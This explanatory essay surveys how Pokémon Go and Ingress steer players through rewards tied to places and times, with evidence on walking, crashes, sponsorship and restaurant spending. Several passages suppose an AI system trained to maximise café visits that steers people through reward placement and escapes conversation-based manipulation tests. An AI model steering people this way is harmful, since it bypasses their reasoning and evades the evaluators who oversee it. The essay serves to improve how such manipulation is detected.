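# How game rewards steer people's movements, and what this shows about detecting AI manipulation

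## What location-based games are and why they bear on AI manipulation

A location-based game is a phone game that requires players to go to real places. The software reads the phone's location and gives players items, points and creatures only at particular spots. The best known is Pokémon Go, which came out in July 2016. Its players advance by walking, and the company that runs it decides which walks earn rewards. Businesses can pay for a spot on the map, usually per visit.

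Location-based games matter to people who test AI systems for manipulation because those tests mostly cover conversation, whereas Pokémon Go influences where people go using very few words.

### A short walk

A location-based game shows players a map of the streets around them, marked with waypoints, which are real places where they can collect rewards. In Pokémon Go these are mainly PokéStops, which give out supplies, and gyms, where players' creatures fight. *The Geography of Pokémon GO* (Colley, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2017), which draws on interviews with players in July and August 2016, reports that the map showed waypoints up to about three kilometres away during the game's first summer.

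A player's nearest PokéStop is a mural two streets away. She walks toward it, and the marker on her screen opens once she is close enough. Following the steps in *Visiting PokéStops and Gyms*, a help page from the game's maker, Niantic, she taps the marker and swipes to spin a disc. She gets a few items, perhaps Poké Balls for catching creatures or potions for healing them. The marker then turns purple, and she can't collect anything more there until it turns blue again, which took at least five minutes in 2016.

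She can wait or walk to another stop. Colley and colleagues point out that where stops are close together, players can walk in a loop and lose very little time to waiting. The map also shows rings around stops she has never visited, and each ring disappears after her first spin there. Niantic says the rings are meant to help players explore new places.

On the way, a creature appears on her map. She has to go to it to catch it, and it will stay there only for a while. That gives her a reason to turn left now, whereas a PokéStop will still be there tomorrow.

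Players can keep pursuing a reward after it is gone. For *Pokémon Go's Legacy At 10 Years Is, Well, Complicated*, the journalist Shepard (2026) spoke to Luke Herr, a player who ended up walking seven or eight miles a day around a university campus in Ohio. Herr remembers searching 40 minutes one night for a creature called a Tauros. It had probably vanished ten minutes into the search, but a bug kept it on his list of nearby Pokémon, so he kept looking for another half hour. Nobody had planned this, and one man's memory of a bug is weak evidence of anything general, but it illustrates that people respond to the reward they expect, whether or not it exists.

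The newer Explorer Gadget, which Pokémon GO (2026) offers to players at level 20 and above, spins PokéStops and tries to catch creatures automatically, up to a daily limit, even while the phone is locked. The player no longer has to tap or aim but still has to walk.

### From Ingress to Scopely

Researchers had studied location-based games for more than a decade before Pokémon Go made them popular. Pokémon Go's direct ancestor is Ingress, which Niantic opened to its first testers in November 2012, when it was a small group inside Google led by John Hanke. Two teams compete for "portals" at statues, murals, libraries and similar landmarks, and a player must come within about 40 metres of a portal to use it. Ed Wu, an engineer on Ingress who now heads the Pokémon Go team, says in Pocket Gamer's *Ed Wu, president of Scopley Explores, on Pokémon Go's legacy* that Ingress players began "changing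 the way they went to work" and how they spent their weekends. Wu is speaking from memory and offers no measurements, but his account suggests that the makers knew early on that a game could change people's commutes.

Niantic left Google in October 2015. By Wu's account, fewer than 20 developers then built Pokémon Go in ten months. They could take waypoints from Ingress instead of surveying the world for them. According to Colley and colleagues, the first Ingress portals came from a collection of historical markers, along with churches, parks, monuments and public art that Niantic found through photos with location data. Ingress players later proposed a much larger number. The rewards that drew tens of millions of people in 2016 were therefore largely in places that a smaller group of earlier players had proposed.

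Niantic no longer runs Pokémon Go. In March 2025 it announced the sale of the game, together with Pikmin Bloom and Monster Hunter Now, to the mobile games company Scopely for $3.5 billion (Niantic, 2025). Scopely belongs to Savvy Games Group, which bought it for $4.9 billion in 2023 and is wholly owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (Skadden, *Scopely To Acquire Niantic Games Business*, 2025). Skadden is the law firm that advised Scopely on both deals. The game's developers stayed on, and in July 2026 they dropped the Niantic name and became Scopely Explore (Pokémon GO, *Introducing Scopely Explore*, 2026). Scopely describes Scopely Explore as a team within the company, not a subsidiary.

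The rest of Niantic became a new company, Niantic Spatial, which kept Ingress and another game, Peridot. Its main business is now building AI models of physical places, and it names industry, defence and robotics as its fields. In studies from before 2025, "Niantic" means the old company, which ran both Ingress and Pokémon Go.

Sensor Tower, which tracks the app market, estimated for Pokémon Go's tenth anniversary that the game had passed 800 million downloads and $9 billion in revenue. The United States accounts for $3.6 billion of that revenue and Japan for $2.4 billion, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest*, although Japan has only about 30 million of the downloads. WN Hub's *Pokémon GO earned $9 billion over the decade* notes that the revenue figure covers only Apple's and Google's app stores, so the true total is higher. An earlier edition of the *Data digest* reports the game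 company's claim of more than a billion downloads, along with lower estimates from another tracker, AppMagic, of 710 million downloads and $6.37 billion in revenue from in-app purchases.

The number of current players is a better measure of Pokémon Go's present influence than downloads, which include people who only tried the game for an afternoon in 2016. Outlook Respawn's *Pokémon Go crosses 9b in mobile revenue at its 10th anniversary* repeats Niantic's count of about 20 million weekly and 10 million daily players in March 2025. Niantic says people play for around 45 minutes a day on average.

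### Reward design, reward schedules and steering

Reward design means deciding which acts earn a reward, how large it is, where and when people can collect it, and who qualifies. For example, on July 9, 2026, thousands of players gathered in New York's Times Square to work together to catch a version of the creature Mewtwo that the game offered only at that event.

The same methods work at a smaller scale. For ten days in November 2025, every action in Ingress earned double points, as Niantic Spatial's *Ingress Year 13* (2025) had announced. The company also cut the distance required for an item called the Kinetic Capsule from eight kilometres to three. These changes increased the rewards for walking, though no portal moved and no message urged players toward a particular street.

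A reward schedule is the order and timing of rewards, as distinct from their total amount. Suppose a game gives each player thirty Poké Balls a month. The designer could release all thirty on the first day, one each day, or a few at a time at unpredictable moments. If players behave differently under these schedules, the schedule is responsible, because the total is the same. Someone who checked only how much the game gave away would find nothing unusual.

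Steering means changing what people do toward a goal that someone else has set, whether or not doing so is wrong. A museum steers people when it waives its entry fee on Sundays, and a shop does so with a loyalty card. The person being steered may share the goal. For example, Wu describes the aim of Pokémon Go as inspiring people "to explore the world together", which many players want to do. A café owner who pays for visits has a different goal, and a player might be glad to serve it or might mind if she knew. Manipulation is narrower than steering. It is roughly influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about exactly what it includes.

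To find out whether a reward steered anyone, an investigator has to compare what people did with what they would have done without it. Suppose 100 players enter a café in a week when a rare creature appears at its door, and 70 of them would have come anyway. The reward then produced 30 added visits. Counting players at the door would show only the total of 100, because nobody can observe the same week without the creature. Researchers therefore use a substitute for that week. For example, they might randomly choose the weeks in which the creature appears, then compare the average number of visits in weeks with and without it.

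Even striking figures are hard to interpret without such a comparison. Colley and colleagues interviewed 375 people playing Pokémon Go in five countries and found that 17% had never been to the place where they were interviewed. They conclude that the game caused those first visits. It probably caused many of them, but 70% of the players said they never played alone, and some who came with friends might have gone somewhere new with them on a summer day even without the game. The survey included only players, so it has no comparison group for estimating how often this happens.

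### What a test of words would miss

Human designers set most of the rewards in these games. Two kinds of AI could take over some of that work.

The first is software trained by reinforcement learning. The program takes an action, receives a numerical score for how well things went, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Researchers also call this score a "reward", but it goes to the program, whereas a Poké Ball goes to a person. A single system can involve both kinds of reward. Suppose an operator lets a program choose where creatures appear and scores it on how many people enter a certain café. After enough attempts, the program might learn to place a rare creature by the door at lunchtime on wet days, when people want somewhere to sit. It could learn this without anyone suggesting it, and without any concept of a café, rain or a customer.

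The second is a language model, which developers make by training software on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They usually then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they can also write code and operate other software, so an operator could ask one to plan a month of rewards for a game or a shop.

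Most tests of AI manipulation were designed for chatbots. A researcher has a model talk with a real or simulated person, then measures propensity, which is how often the model tries to manipulate, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result. The natural evidence for propensity is the transcript, which a reader can check for lies, flattery, false urgency and similar tactics.

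The café program produces no transcript, only a table of places, times and creatures. Every line is accurate because the creature did appear there, so a reader looking for deception would find none. The effect could be detected only by comparing where people went with where they would have gone otherwise. Measures of efficacy work somewhat better because they are based on changes in people rather than on text. But a researcher who measures only changes that follow a conversation will still miss those that happen without one.

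Researchers have not shown that Pokémon Go or Ingress manipulates its players. Much of the reward design is visible: a player sees the stop, knows roughly what it will give her, and can walk past it. However, Colley and colleagues observe that players learn little about the underlying algorithms. Shepard lists complaints about higher prices, more advertising and unpopular design changes, but these concern the game's price and quality rather than any subversion of players' reasoning.

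Location-based games use rewards to steer the movements of millions of people. The designers are mostly human, and the rewards are mostly visible. An AI system that designed rewards could make them less visible, adjust them far more often, or tailor them to each person. An evaluation would need a way to detect such a system when it steers people through rewards rather than conversation. Detecting the steering would not be enough to show that it was wrong, because that also depends on what people knew about the rewards and what they had agreed to.

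## How rewards tied to places change where players go

The designer of a location-based game first decides where to put the waypoints. In 2016, most of Pokémon Go's waypoints were in cities. Colley and colleagues picked 20 US counties at random from each of six classes, ranging from the centres of large cities to remote countryside, and collected the location of every PokéStop in them from Niantic's servers. The most urban counties averaged about 2.9 PokéStops per square kilometre. The most rural averaged 0.03, or one stop per 33 square kilometres. When the team asked players to describe somewhere the game was boring, 15% named rural areas.

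PokéStops were unevenly spread within cities too. Colley and colleagues compared census tracts, small areas defined by the US Census, in Chicago and Detroit. With population density held equal, they estimated that a Detroit tract where everyone was white and non-Hispanic would have 26.8 more PokéStops per square kilometre than a tract where nobody was. The average Detroit tract had 5.7. In Chicago, the clearest link was with the racial makeup of the surrounding tracts. The same comparison there gave a difference of 21.7 stops per square kilometre, and the average was 17.6. Because these estimates compare extremes, the gap between most pairs of neighbourhoods would be smaller. When the team replaced race with income in the analysis, they found no significant effect in either city.

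This pattern could have arisen without anyone intending it. Most waypoints came from places that Ingress players had proposed, and Colley and colleagues point out that maps built by volunteers usually cover cities and better-off areas best. As a result, the game rewarded people for leaving rural areas and minority neighbourhoods and gave others little reason to go there. The team infers from the map of stops that players who crossed between neighbourhoods mostly travelled out of these areas, but they did not track anyone. They suggest that designers could compensate by making stops refill faster, or rare creatures appear more often, where stops are scarce.

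### Distance, waiting time and deadlines

The interaction distance, which is how close a player must be to use a waypoint, was originally 40 metres. If waypoints are spread evenly across a neighbourhood, a player walking down a straight street can then use those in a strip 80 metres wide. Doubling the distance would let her use about twice as many without leaving her route. A shorter interaction distance therefore gives her more reason to leave her route, and it brings her closer to the door of whatever stands at the waypoint.

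The time a PokéStop takes to refill affects whether a player waits or moves on. At launch, it took five minutes, long enough to walk about 330 metres at four kilometres an hour. A player walking a loop of that length with four stops could keep collecting without waiting, because each stop would have refilled by the time she returned. A player with only one stop nearby collects a quarter as much and has to wait between collections.

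A lure is an item that makes creatures appear more often around a PokéStop, so it gives players a reason to stay somewhere they would otherwise pass through. At a Pokémon Go event on March 14, 2026, lures lasted three hours, according to Serebii's *Tuesday* (2026). The event ran from 2 to 5 p.m., so a single lure could keep a group in one place for all of it. Incense attracts creatures to the player instead of to a place. In October 2020, Niantic limited incense's stronger effect to players who were walking, so those who had been using it while sitting still had to start moving to get the same benefit (Pokémon GO, 2020).

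Raids, which are group battles against a powerful creature at a gym, add a deadline. One form of the creature Enamorus debuted on February 14, 2026, during an event that ran only from 2 to 5 p.m., when players could collect up to six free raid passes by spinning the discs at gyms (Pokémon GO, 2026). Someone who usually walked in the park at 11 a.m. had a reason to go three hours later. Designers can also set several deadlines in one day. The schedule for a raid event on July 26, 2026, put different creatures in three blocks starting at 10 a.m., 1 p.m. and 4 p.m. (Pokémon GO, 2026). A player who wanted creatures from all three blocks had to keep coming back to the game through the day.

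Daily bonuses work over a longer period. In 2021 players earned triple the usual points for the first creature they caught each day, so one catch on each of two days earned more than two catches on the same day. A streak gives players a stronger reason to play every day, since its reward typically grows with each consecutive day and starts again after a missed one. Daily rewards give players little reason to go anywhere in particular unless the designer ties them to a waypoint, as Niantic did with raid passes that players could collect only at gyms.

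### A simple model of the choice

Economists often describe choices between places with a formula called the multinomial logit model. Each place has a value to the player, written u, which includes what she would enjoy there minus the trouble of getting there. The chance that she picks place j is

P(j) = exp(u_j) / Σ exp(u)

where exp(u) means the number 2.718 raised to the power u, and the sum runs over all the places she could choose. A reward at place j adds to u_j. The places with higher values attract more people, but not everyone, because tastes and circumstances differ in ways the formula treats as random.

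As a made-up example, a park has a value of 1.0 and a square has a value of 0.5. Their exponentials are 2.72 and 1.65, so the square draws 1.65 / 4.37, or 38% of players. A reward worth 1.0 raises the square's value to 1.5 and its exponential to 4.48, so it then draws 4.48 / 7.20, or 62%.

A reward's effect depends on how likely people already were to choose the place it is tied to. A reward worth 1.0 always multiplies the odds of choosing a place by 2.7. That raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 1% chance only to a little under 3%. Rewards therefore have the largest effect on people who were close to undecided. A designer who wants to send players somewhere they would almost never go needs a much bigger reward.

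The example so far assumes that everyone goes out. Suppose players can also stay at home, and that home has the same value as the park, 1.0. Without a reward, about 38 of every 100 people stay at home, 38 go to the park and 23 go to the square. With the reward, 27 stay at home, 27 go to the park and 45 go to the square. Of the square's 22 extra visitors, half would otherwise have stayed at home and half would have gone to the park.

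That even split follows from the formula, which takes the square's new visitors from the other options in proportion to how popular they were. Real people may be more willing to swap a park for a square than to leave the house. The model helps keep track of the possibilities, but only data on what people did can show how many of the 22 would have stayed at home.

### Keeping players at home and sending them out again

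During the COVID-19 pandemic, Niantic redesigned its rewards so that people could play Pokémon Go without travelling. Inquirer Technology's *'Pokémon Go' pivots to support at-home play* (2020) described the change that March as making creatures find the players. On March 31, 2020, Pokémon GO (2020) announced that it would temporarily double the interaction distance. The Remote Raid Pass followed two weeks later and let a player join any raid on her screen of nearby raids, wherever she was. Pokémon GO's *New ways to raid, power up your Pokémon* (2020) said a pass would cost 100 PokéCoins, the game's currency, after an introductory bundle that cost one coin. Players would also get one task a day without visiting a PokéStop, and their companion creature would fetch gifts from nearby stops.

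In the model, these changes raised the value of staying at home. Niantic planned from the start to limit one of them. Remote players would have the same attack power as players at the gym when the feature launched, but less later.

The company started to withdraw its temporary bonuses that autumn. From October 1, it limited incense and restored the normal walking distance for hatching an egg. Seven weeks later, as conditions worsened in many countries, it brought back the stronger incense for players standing still and had the companion creatures deliver more gifts, according to the notice that GamePress (2020) reproduced. Niantic promised in *Our Evolving Approach to COVID-19 Changes in Pokémon GO* (2020) to keep the temporary bonuses until at least June 2021.

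In the summer of 2021, Niantic began rewarding players for going out again. Pokémon GO (2021) announced ten times the usual points for a player's first spin of a new PokéStop, up to two free raid passes a day from gyms, and better incense for players on the move. Niantic would also cut the interaction distance back to 40 metres, starting with the United States and New Zealand.

Players objected to the shorter distance and organised a boycott. Niantic restored 80 metres in New Zealand on August 17 and worldwide about a week later, Anime News Network (2021) reported. In Pokémon GO's *What we heard*, the executive producer, Steve Wang, confirmed that 80 metres would be permanent and wrote that waypoints were one way the company tried to "nudge" players to "walk an extra kilometer or two". He used the word loosely, because a nudge in the stricter sense leaves people's incentives mostly unchanged,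 whereas players get supplies at a PokéStop.

Niantic next made it more expensive to raid from home and more rewarding to raid in person. By 2023, according to Pokémon GO (2023), remote passes had "come to dominate the experience" in a way the company never intended. From April 6 that year, Niantic limited players to five remote raids a day and gave those who fought the hardest raids in person more of an item that strengthens creatures. It also raised the price of a single remote pass from 100 to 195 PokéCoins, or about $2, and of a pack of three from 300 to 525, as GameSpot's *Niantic Raises Prices Of Pokemon Go Remote Raid Passes, Implements Daily Limit* (2023) reported.

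Pokémon GO (2025) later raised the limit to ten a day, and the developers lifted it entirely around the July 2026 raid event. They still give players who turn up in person some advantages, including extra points in another type of group battle.

This history is good evidence of what the designers wanted and how easily they could change the rewards, but much weaker evidence of what players did, because the announcements contain no figures on movement. For a few weeks during the 2021 test, American players had to come within 40 metres of a stop while players in most other countries could stay 80 metres away, so Niantic could have compared how walking changed in the two groups. Results from New Zealand would have been harder to interpret, because a lockdown there forced the company to change the settings again.

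### How much more people walked

A reward that draws extra visitors to a place may add movement, by bringing out people who would otherwise have stayed in, or redirect it, by attracting people who would have been out somewhere else. The difference is important to anyone studying whether the game makes people more active, though a café owner might not care, since the café gains a visit either way.

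Step counts are the best available evidence of whether a game makes people move more, because swapping one walk for another of the same length leaves the total unchanged. Howe, Suharlim and colleagues (2016), in *Gotta catch'em all! Pokémon GO and physical activity among young adults*, recruited 1,182 American iPhone users aged 18 to 35 through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants sent in screenshots of the step counts their phones had recorded automatically. Of these participants, 560 had reached level 5 in Pokémon Go, which takes about two hours of walking.

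The players averaged 4,256 steps a day in the four weeks before they installed the game. Their average rose to 5,123 in the first week after installation, then fell each week, to 4,994, 4,693, 4,499, 4,108 and 3,985. Howe and colleagues subtracted the change among non-players over the same period, a method called difference in differences. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as good weather. They estimated that the game added 955 steps a day in the first week, or about 11 minutes of walking, and that the effect had disappeared by the sixth week.

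The sixth-week estimate of 130 extra steps a day is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 593 fewer to 853 more. The data are compatible with no lasting effect, but also with one almost as large as in the first week, though the falling weekly averages make the second possibility less plausible. The early figures may also be too high, because the phones counted steps only when people carried them, and players may have carried theirs more than before since they needed them to play Pokémon Go.

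Althoff, White and Horvitz (2016), in *Influence of Pokémon Go on Physical Activity*, avoided that problem by using data from Microsoft's fitness wristbands. They identified players by Bing searches that only a player was likely to make, such as for a tool that calculates a creature's strength. They compared 792 players with a large random sample of other wristband users over the 30 days before and the 30 days after each player's first such search. Players took an average of 192 more steps a day in the second period than in the first, while the comparison group took 50 fewer.

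Timing partly explains the difference from Howe's 955. Over the first four weeks, players in Howe's survey averaged about 570 more steps a day than before. Howe and colleagues also left out people who had barely started the game, whereas in the wristband data anyone who made a single search counted as a player. Some of those searchers may have begun playing days before they searched, which would have put part of the increase into the "before" period.

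Among the 50 people who made at least ten searches about playing the game, daily steps rose much more, from 5,756 to 7,229. Althoff and colleagues argue that the game caused this, since the increase in walking grew steadily with the number of searches. That pattern makes a coincidence less likely, but someone with a free month might have both walked more and spent more time reading about the game. The comparison group would not correct for that.

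Walking declined again in both groups after three to four weeks, though the keenest players stayed above their starting level until the data ended. Althoff and colleagues estimated that the game had added 144 billion steps in the United States by multiplying 192 extra steps a day by 30 days and 25 million players. The total is large because there were so many players. The share of players averaging 8,000 steps a day, roughly the official activity guideline, hardly changed, from 22.0% before to 21.9% after.

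Most later studies also found that players walk more. Of the 27 studies in the systematic review *Effects of Pokémon GO on Physical Activity and Psychological and Social Outcomes*, 19 found positive effects on physical activity. Results were more mixed among the 12 studies that compared players with non-players, 7 of which found that players were significantly more active.

The extra walking seems to be part of playing the game rather than a new habit. Gabbiadini, Sagioglou and Greitemeyer (2018), in *Original dataset used in the article*, surveyed 981 people and found that the exercise required to play accounted for the higher activity of those who used the app more. They concluded that adopting the app did not reliably change people's general behaviour. The survey relied on self-reports, but its conclusion fits the step counts, which fell within weeks as the novelty wore off.

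### Where people went

Colley and colleagues asked players directly whether they had gone to different places, which step counts can't show. Almost 60% said they had visited at least one new place while playing, most often a park, and 9% had gone to a town or city that was new to them. The players had travelled a median of three kilometres to the interview spot. Nearly half had also bought something on an outing, usually food or drink.

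Without a comparison group, these answers can't show how many of the players would otherwise have stayed at home. The interviews also took place at the height of the game's popularity, in spots where the interviewers had already seen people playing. The typical player they met was playing for about two hours a day, and casual players probably explored less.

Graells-Garrido, Ferres and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Pokémon Go on The Pulse of the City*, studied phone users in general instead. The game reached Chile on August 3, 2016, and the team used anonymous records from the country's largest phone company for the week before and the week after. They counted how many of 142,988 Santiago phones, all active on every day of the study, connected to the network in each of 499 zones. For every minute from 6 a.m. to midnight, they estimated how much these counts differed between the two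 weeks, allowing for the day of the week, the type of neighbourhood and the number of waypoints in each zone.

The largest increase was at 12:31 p.m., when 13.8% more phones connected after the launch than before. At 9:38 p.m. the increase was 9.6%. Each peak fell within a period of about 50 minutes in which the difference was statistically significant. Most of the other significant periods lasted only a few minutes, and three of them, late in the evening, had 4 to 5% fewer connections. With more than a thousand separate estimates, some short periods would look significant by chance, so the lunchtime and evening peaks deserve the most weight.

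On weekdays the increases came mainly around commuting times and lunch, and at midday they were largest in the historic centre. On weekend nights they spread across the city, especially near parks and squares. Graells-Garrido and colleagues concluded that people mostly played along their usual routes and went out near home at the weekend. This is reasonable, but they inferred it from the times and places of the increases, without tracking individuals. They also had data for only one weekend after the launch.

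A larger problem is that a phone appears in these records only when it uses mobile data, and playing Pokémon Go uses mobile data. Someone who had always eaten lunch in the square would connect more often once she began playing there, even though she was going to the same place as before. Some of the 13.8% may have been people who were already outside. The team could not tell who was playing. It also had no similar city without the game for comparison, so anything else that changed between the two weeks could have affected the result.

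The Santiago data can't distinguish added movement from redirected movement either. A rise across the whole city suggests that more people were out, while a rise in one zone could come from people leaving another. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need location records for individual players and similar non-players, from before and after a reward appeared. The records would show whether a player who is now in a park at nine in the evening used to be at home at that time, which would mean added movement, or in a different park, which would mean redirected movement.

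Car crashes provide unusually precise evidence about location. In *Death by Pokémon GO*, Faccio and McConnell (2020) studied nearly 12,000 police accident reports from Tippecanoe County, Indiana, covering March 2015 to November 2016. They again used difference in differences, comparing the change in crashes near PokéStops with the change elsewhere in the county. In the 148 days after the game's release, they found 136 extra crashes near PokéStops, which was 48% of the increase across the whole county. They attributed 33 injuries and two deaths to those crashes, though the victims were not necessarily players.

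Two patterns make the game a likely cause. In their working paper, Faccio and McConnell found that the effect per location was more than four times as large within 50 metres of a stop as within 500. The effect also shrank as people lost interest in the game. By the autumn, it had fallen to 42% of its July level, and the number of daily players had fallen to 38%. A change in fuel prices or student numbers would be unlikely to produce both patterns.

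More crashes near a PokéStop could mean that more people drove there or that drivers were playing at the wheel. To separate these explanations, Faccio and McConnell compared PokéStops with gyms. A driver passing a PokéStop at 50 kilometres an hour had about seven seconds to collect from it, which was enough, but a gym battle took several minutes and was practically impossible to finish from a moving car. Crashes rose significantly more near PokéStops than near gyms, which points to distracted drivers. The game stopped allowing play while driving in November 2016, according to WISH-TV's *Purdue study looks at popular game and connection to car accidents*.

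The test works only if PokéStops and gyms attracted similar amounts of extra traffic. If more people drove to PokéStops than to gyms because they needed supplies, some of the 136 crashes came from added or redirected journeys, not from people playing at the wheel. The comparison between near and far locations would also count a crash as extra even if it would otherwise have happened elsewhere in the county. Faccio and McConnell couldn't check for these problems because they had no records of the drivers' routes.

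## How businesses pay for visits, and what happens to spending

A player who walks to a waypoint outside a café may go in and buy something, so the café has a reason to pay for the waypoint. From Pokémon Go's first weeks, Niantic planned to sell such sponsored locations. According to Adweek's *Pokémon Go to Sell Location Sponsorships*, Niantic's chief executive, John Hanke, described them in the summer of 2016 as a source of revenue alongside in-game purchases. eWeek reported that advertisers would pay a fee each time a player visited.

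Hanke thought sponsored locations were a "better business model for games" than selling items, because they put less pressure on developers to make the game itself profitable (Wawro, 2017, *Pokemon Go dev says sponsored locations can earn it nearly $0.50*). They also give the company a new reason to care where its players go.

### From application to visit

Niantic's *Sponsored Locations for Business* describes how small and medium-sized firms can sponsor a location. A shop applies, and if Niantic accepts it, the owner adds a photo, a description and perhaps a special offer. A waypoint then appears on the map at the shop's address, either as a PokéStop (the standard version) or a gym (the premium version). Players can see it from about 500 metres away, but they have to come within 40 to 50 metres to collect anything. Niantic counts a visit only then, so a player could count as a visitor from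 across the street.

Owners with a gym could also choose one hour a month for a raid. Niantic suggested that restaurants pick 6 p.m. to attract diners, and that other businesses might choose a slow time. A player who sees a raid starting at 3 p.m. has no obvious way to tell that the shop is usually empty then.

Afterwards, the owner sees totals for the location but no information about individual players. Niantic has since suspended the small-business programme and stopped taking applications. Large chains negotiate their own deals.

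### The price of a visit

In 2017 Mathieu de Fayet, a Niantic vice president, was quoted as saying that partners paid $0.15 for each visitor. Niantic then told the news site TechCrunch that this was wrong, possibly because of a translation error, and that sponsors spent "less than $0.50 / daily unique visit", according to PYMNTS's *Niantic Charges Pokémon GO Sponsors Up To 50 Cents Per Visitor*. Under that wording, a player who visits the same restaurant three times in a day should count once. The correction gives only an upper limit, so the price could still have been $0.15, and it could have varied by sponsor.

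De Fayet also said that each participating McDonald's in Japan had attracted 2,000 visitors a day at the game's peak, and that sponsored locations had attracted 500 million visits in all. Both figures are company claims, and neither shows how many people would have gone anyway. Using 2,000 daily visitors at each of 3,000 restaurants and $0.50 a visit, TechCrunch estimated that Niantic could have earned as much as $3 million a day. At $0.15 a visit, the total would be $900,000. Even the lower figure is doubtful as an average, because it uses visitor numbers from the game's busiest weeks.

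Small firms paid a flat fee rather than a fee per visit. Dunham, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Pokémon GO as an Advertising Platform*, give the price as $1 a day for a PokéStop and $2 for a gym. A chain that pays per visit is charged even for regular customers who happen to open the game at its door, while a shop on a flat fee pays nothing extra for them.

### Sponsors from 2016 to 2026

Fortune (2016) reported that nearly 3,000 McDonald's restaurants in Japan had become waypoints by August 2016. The phone company Sprint and 7,800 Starbucks cafés followed in the United States. Niantic announced its programme for small businesses in late 2019 and gave 1,000 of them free membership during the pandemic. The McDonald's deal in Japan ended in October 2020, but 13,500 of the chain's American restaurants became PokéStops and gyms from December 2024 to March 2025, according to PocketGamer.biz.

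Sponsorship grew again in 2026. On July 9, Pokémon Go's Japanese account announced that the partnership with McDonald's Japan would return after almost six years, according to Famitsu's *『ポケモンGO』×マクドナルドのコラボが復活！* (2026). The next day, about 30,000 Coca-Cola vending machines across Japan began to appear as PokéStops, with some due to become gyms later. The press release, reproduced in Famitsu's *日本コカ・コーラが『ポケモンGO』とパートナーシップ締結* (2026), also described a campaign planned for September that would give a Pokémon Go stamp to customers who bought drinks through Coca-Cola's app, so that reward required a purchase, not just a visit. Neither company published the price of its sponsorship.

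Several retailers used rewards that players could get only by visiting a shop:

- Lego Stores offered raids and a stamp rally, in which players collected stamps at waypoints in participating shops, from August 3 to September 30, according to Pokémon GO (2026).
- Adidas has gyms at 201 stores until January 15, 2027. Reynolds (2026), in *Pokémon Go x adidas store locations, Timed Research rewards*, explains that a set of tasks unlocks when a player gets close to one. The tasks include walking 55 kilometres in total, which she can do anywhere.
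- Best Buy, GameStop and Target had sponsored gyms in the United States for an event that ended on October 20. Players had to go to a shop to claim the event's tasks, and visiting the retailers' websites did not count, as Kicevski (2026), in *Pokémon GO Adds Unannounced TCG 30th Anniversary Gyms*, reports.
- All 11 Apple Stores in Japan were due to become PokéStops from November 16 to 30, according to Saiga NAK's *Apple Stores Become Pokémon GO PokéStops!* (2026).

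These sponsors probably differ in how many visits they gain. Someone who travels across a city to unlock the Adidas tasks might never have gone to the store otherwise. Many players near a vending machine on a residential street would be walking past it anyway.

### What an added visit costs

Suppose 100 players visit a sponsored café in a day and the café pays $0.50 for each, the top of Niantic's range. The bill is $50. If 40 of the visits would not have happened without the reward, the café paid $1.25 for each added visit.

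Suppose one in four of those 40 added visitors buys something, and the café makes $3 on each sale after paying for ingredients. It earns $30 from them, or $0.75 per added visit, and loses $20 on the day. It would break even if two-thirds of the visits were added ones. At $0.15 a visit, the bill would be only $15 and the café would be $15 ahead. The difference between the price first quoted and the limit Niantic later gave is enough to turn a profit into a loss.

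This leaves out possible gains from new customers who come back and regulars who stay longer and order a second coffee. Under the same assumptions, a small shop paying a flat $2 a day for a gym would need only three added visits a day to cover the fee.

The café needs to know what share of visits are added to tell whether it is making money. The game company also needs to know this if it wants to set a price that sponsors will keep paying. In the short term, though, the company earns the same from a regular customer as from a new one, so it has little reason to check. It could increase its income by putting waypoints where people already go.

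Anyone evaluating an AI system that places rewards also needs to know what share of visits the rewards added, because a system scored on total visits could do well just by putting creatures outside cafés that were already busy.

### Restaurants near waypoints in Houston

*The Impact of an Augmented-Reality Game on Local Businesses* (Pamuru, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan, 2021) is the most useful study of spending, and it covers waypoints that nobody had paid for. It treats the release of Pokémon Go as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that divides people or businesses into groups for comparison. When the game came out, some restaurants in Houston, Texas, happened to have a waypoint nearby and others did not. The restaurants had not applied for one, so the results are not skewed by the traits that may set paying sponsors apart, such as being unusually good at marketing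 or unusually keen on the game.

The team had no sales records, so it used online reviews as a proxy. It collected reviews from March to October 2016 for more than 3,400 restaurants, 327 of which had a waypoint nearby. After the game's release, restaurants near waypoints received 5.7% more reviews and their average rating rose by 0.273 stars, according to *The Pokémon Go Effect on Restaurant Business*, a summary from ISB, the business school where Pamuru works. The researchers used earlier research on how ratings affect restaurants' income to estimate that this could mean 4.4% more revenue.

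Reviews are an imperfect measure of sales. Players already have their phones out, so they may be more likely than other diners to post a review. They may also give higher ratings because they enjoyed the game, which is close to the team's explanation for the rise in ratings. A restaurant could therefore get more and better reviews without serving many more meals.

The waypoints were also not placed at random. Khern-am-nuai told Bdaily (*Augmented reality apps cause restaurant profits to rocket*, 2017) that most developers use past foot traffic to choose such spots. Comparing each restaurant with its own earlier months accounts for some places always being busier, but not for a district that was becoming more popular that summer for other reasons.

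A smaller study by Kondamudi, Protano and Alhoori (2017) found a different pattern. It compared Yelp reviews of 100 heavily reviewed restaurants in 26 American and British cities, 50 with a PokéStop nearby and 50 without, from August to November 2016 with those from the same months of 2015. It reported a slight drop near PokéStops, but only the restaurants without one had a statistically significant change, and the study did not test whether the two groups differed from each other. The restaurants were also already very popular, so they may have had few empty tables for players to fill. The Houston study is stronger evidence because it covered far more restaurants, including less busy ones.

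A paid waypoint could have a larger effect than the ones in Houston because it stands at the sponsor's own door, carries the sponsor's name and can host a raid at an hour the sponsor chooses. It could also have a smaller effect, because the Houston data cover the months when the game was most popular and a new waypoint today competes with many others. The 4.4% gain also doesn't account for any fee the sponsor would pay. Being near a waypoint probably helped Houston restaurants a little in 2016, but a sponsor can't use that figure to predict its own return.

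### What sponsors say

Dunham and colleagues interviewed the owners and staff of 35 small and medium-sized businesses in the sponsorship programme in 2021. Twenty reported more foot traffic. Nineteen were unsure whether the programme worked, including eight of those who had reported an increase.

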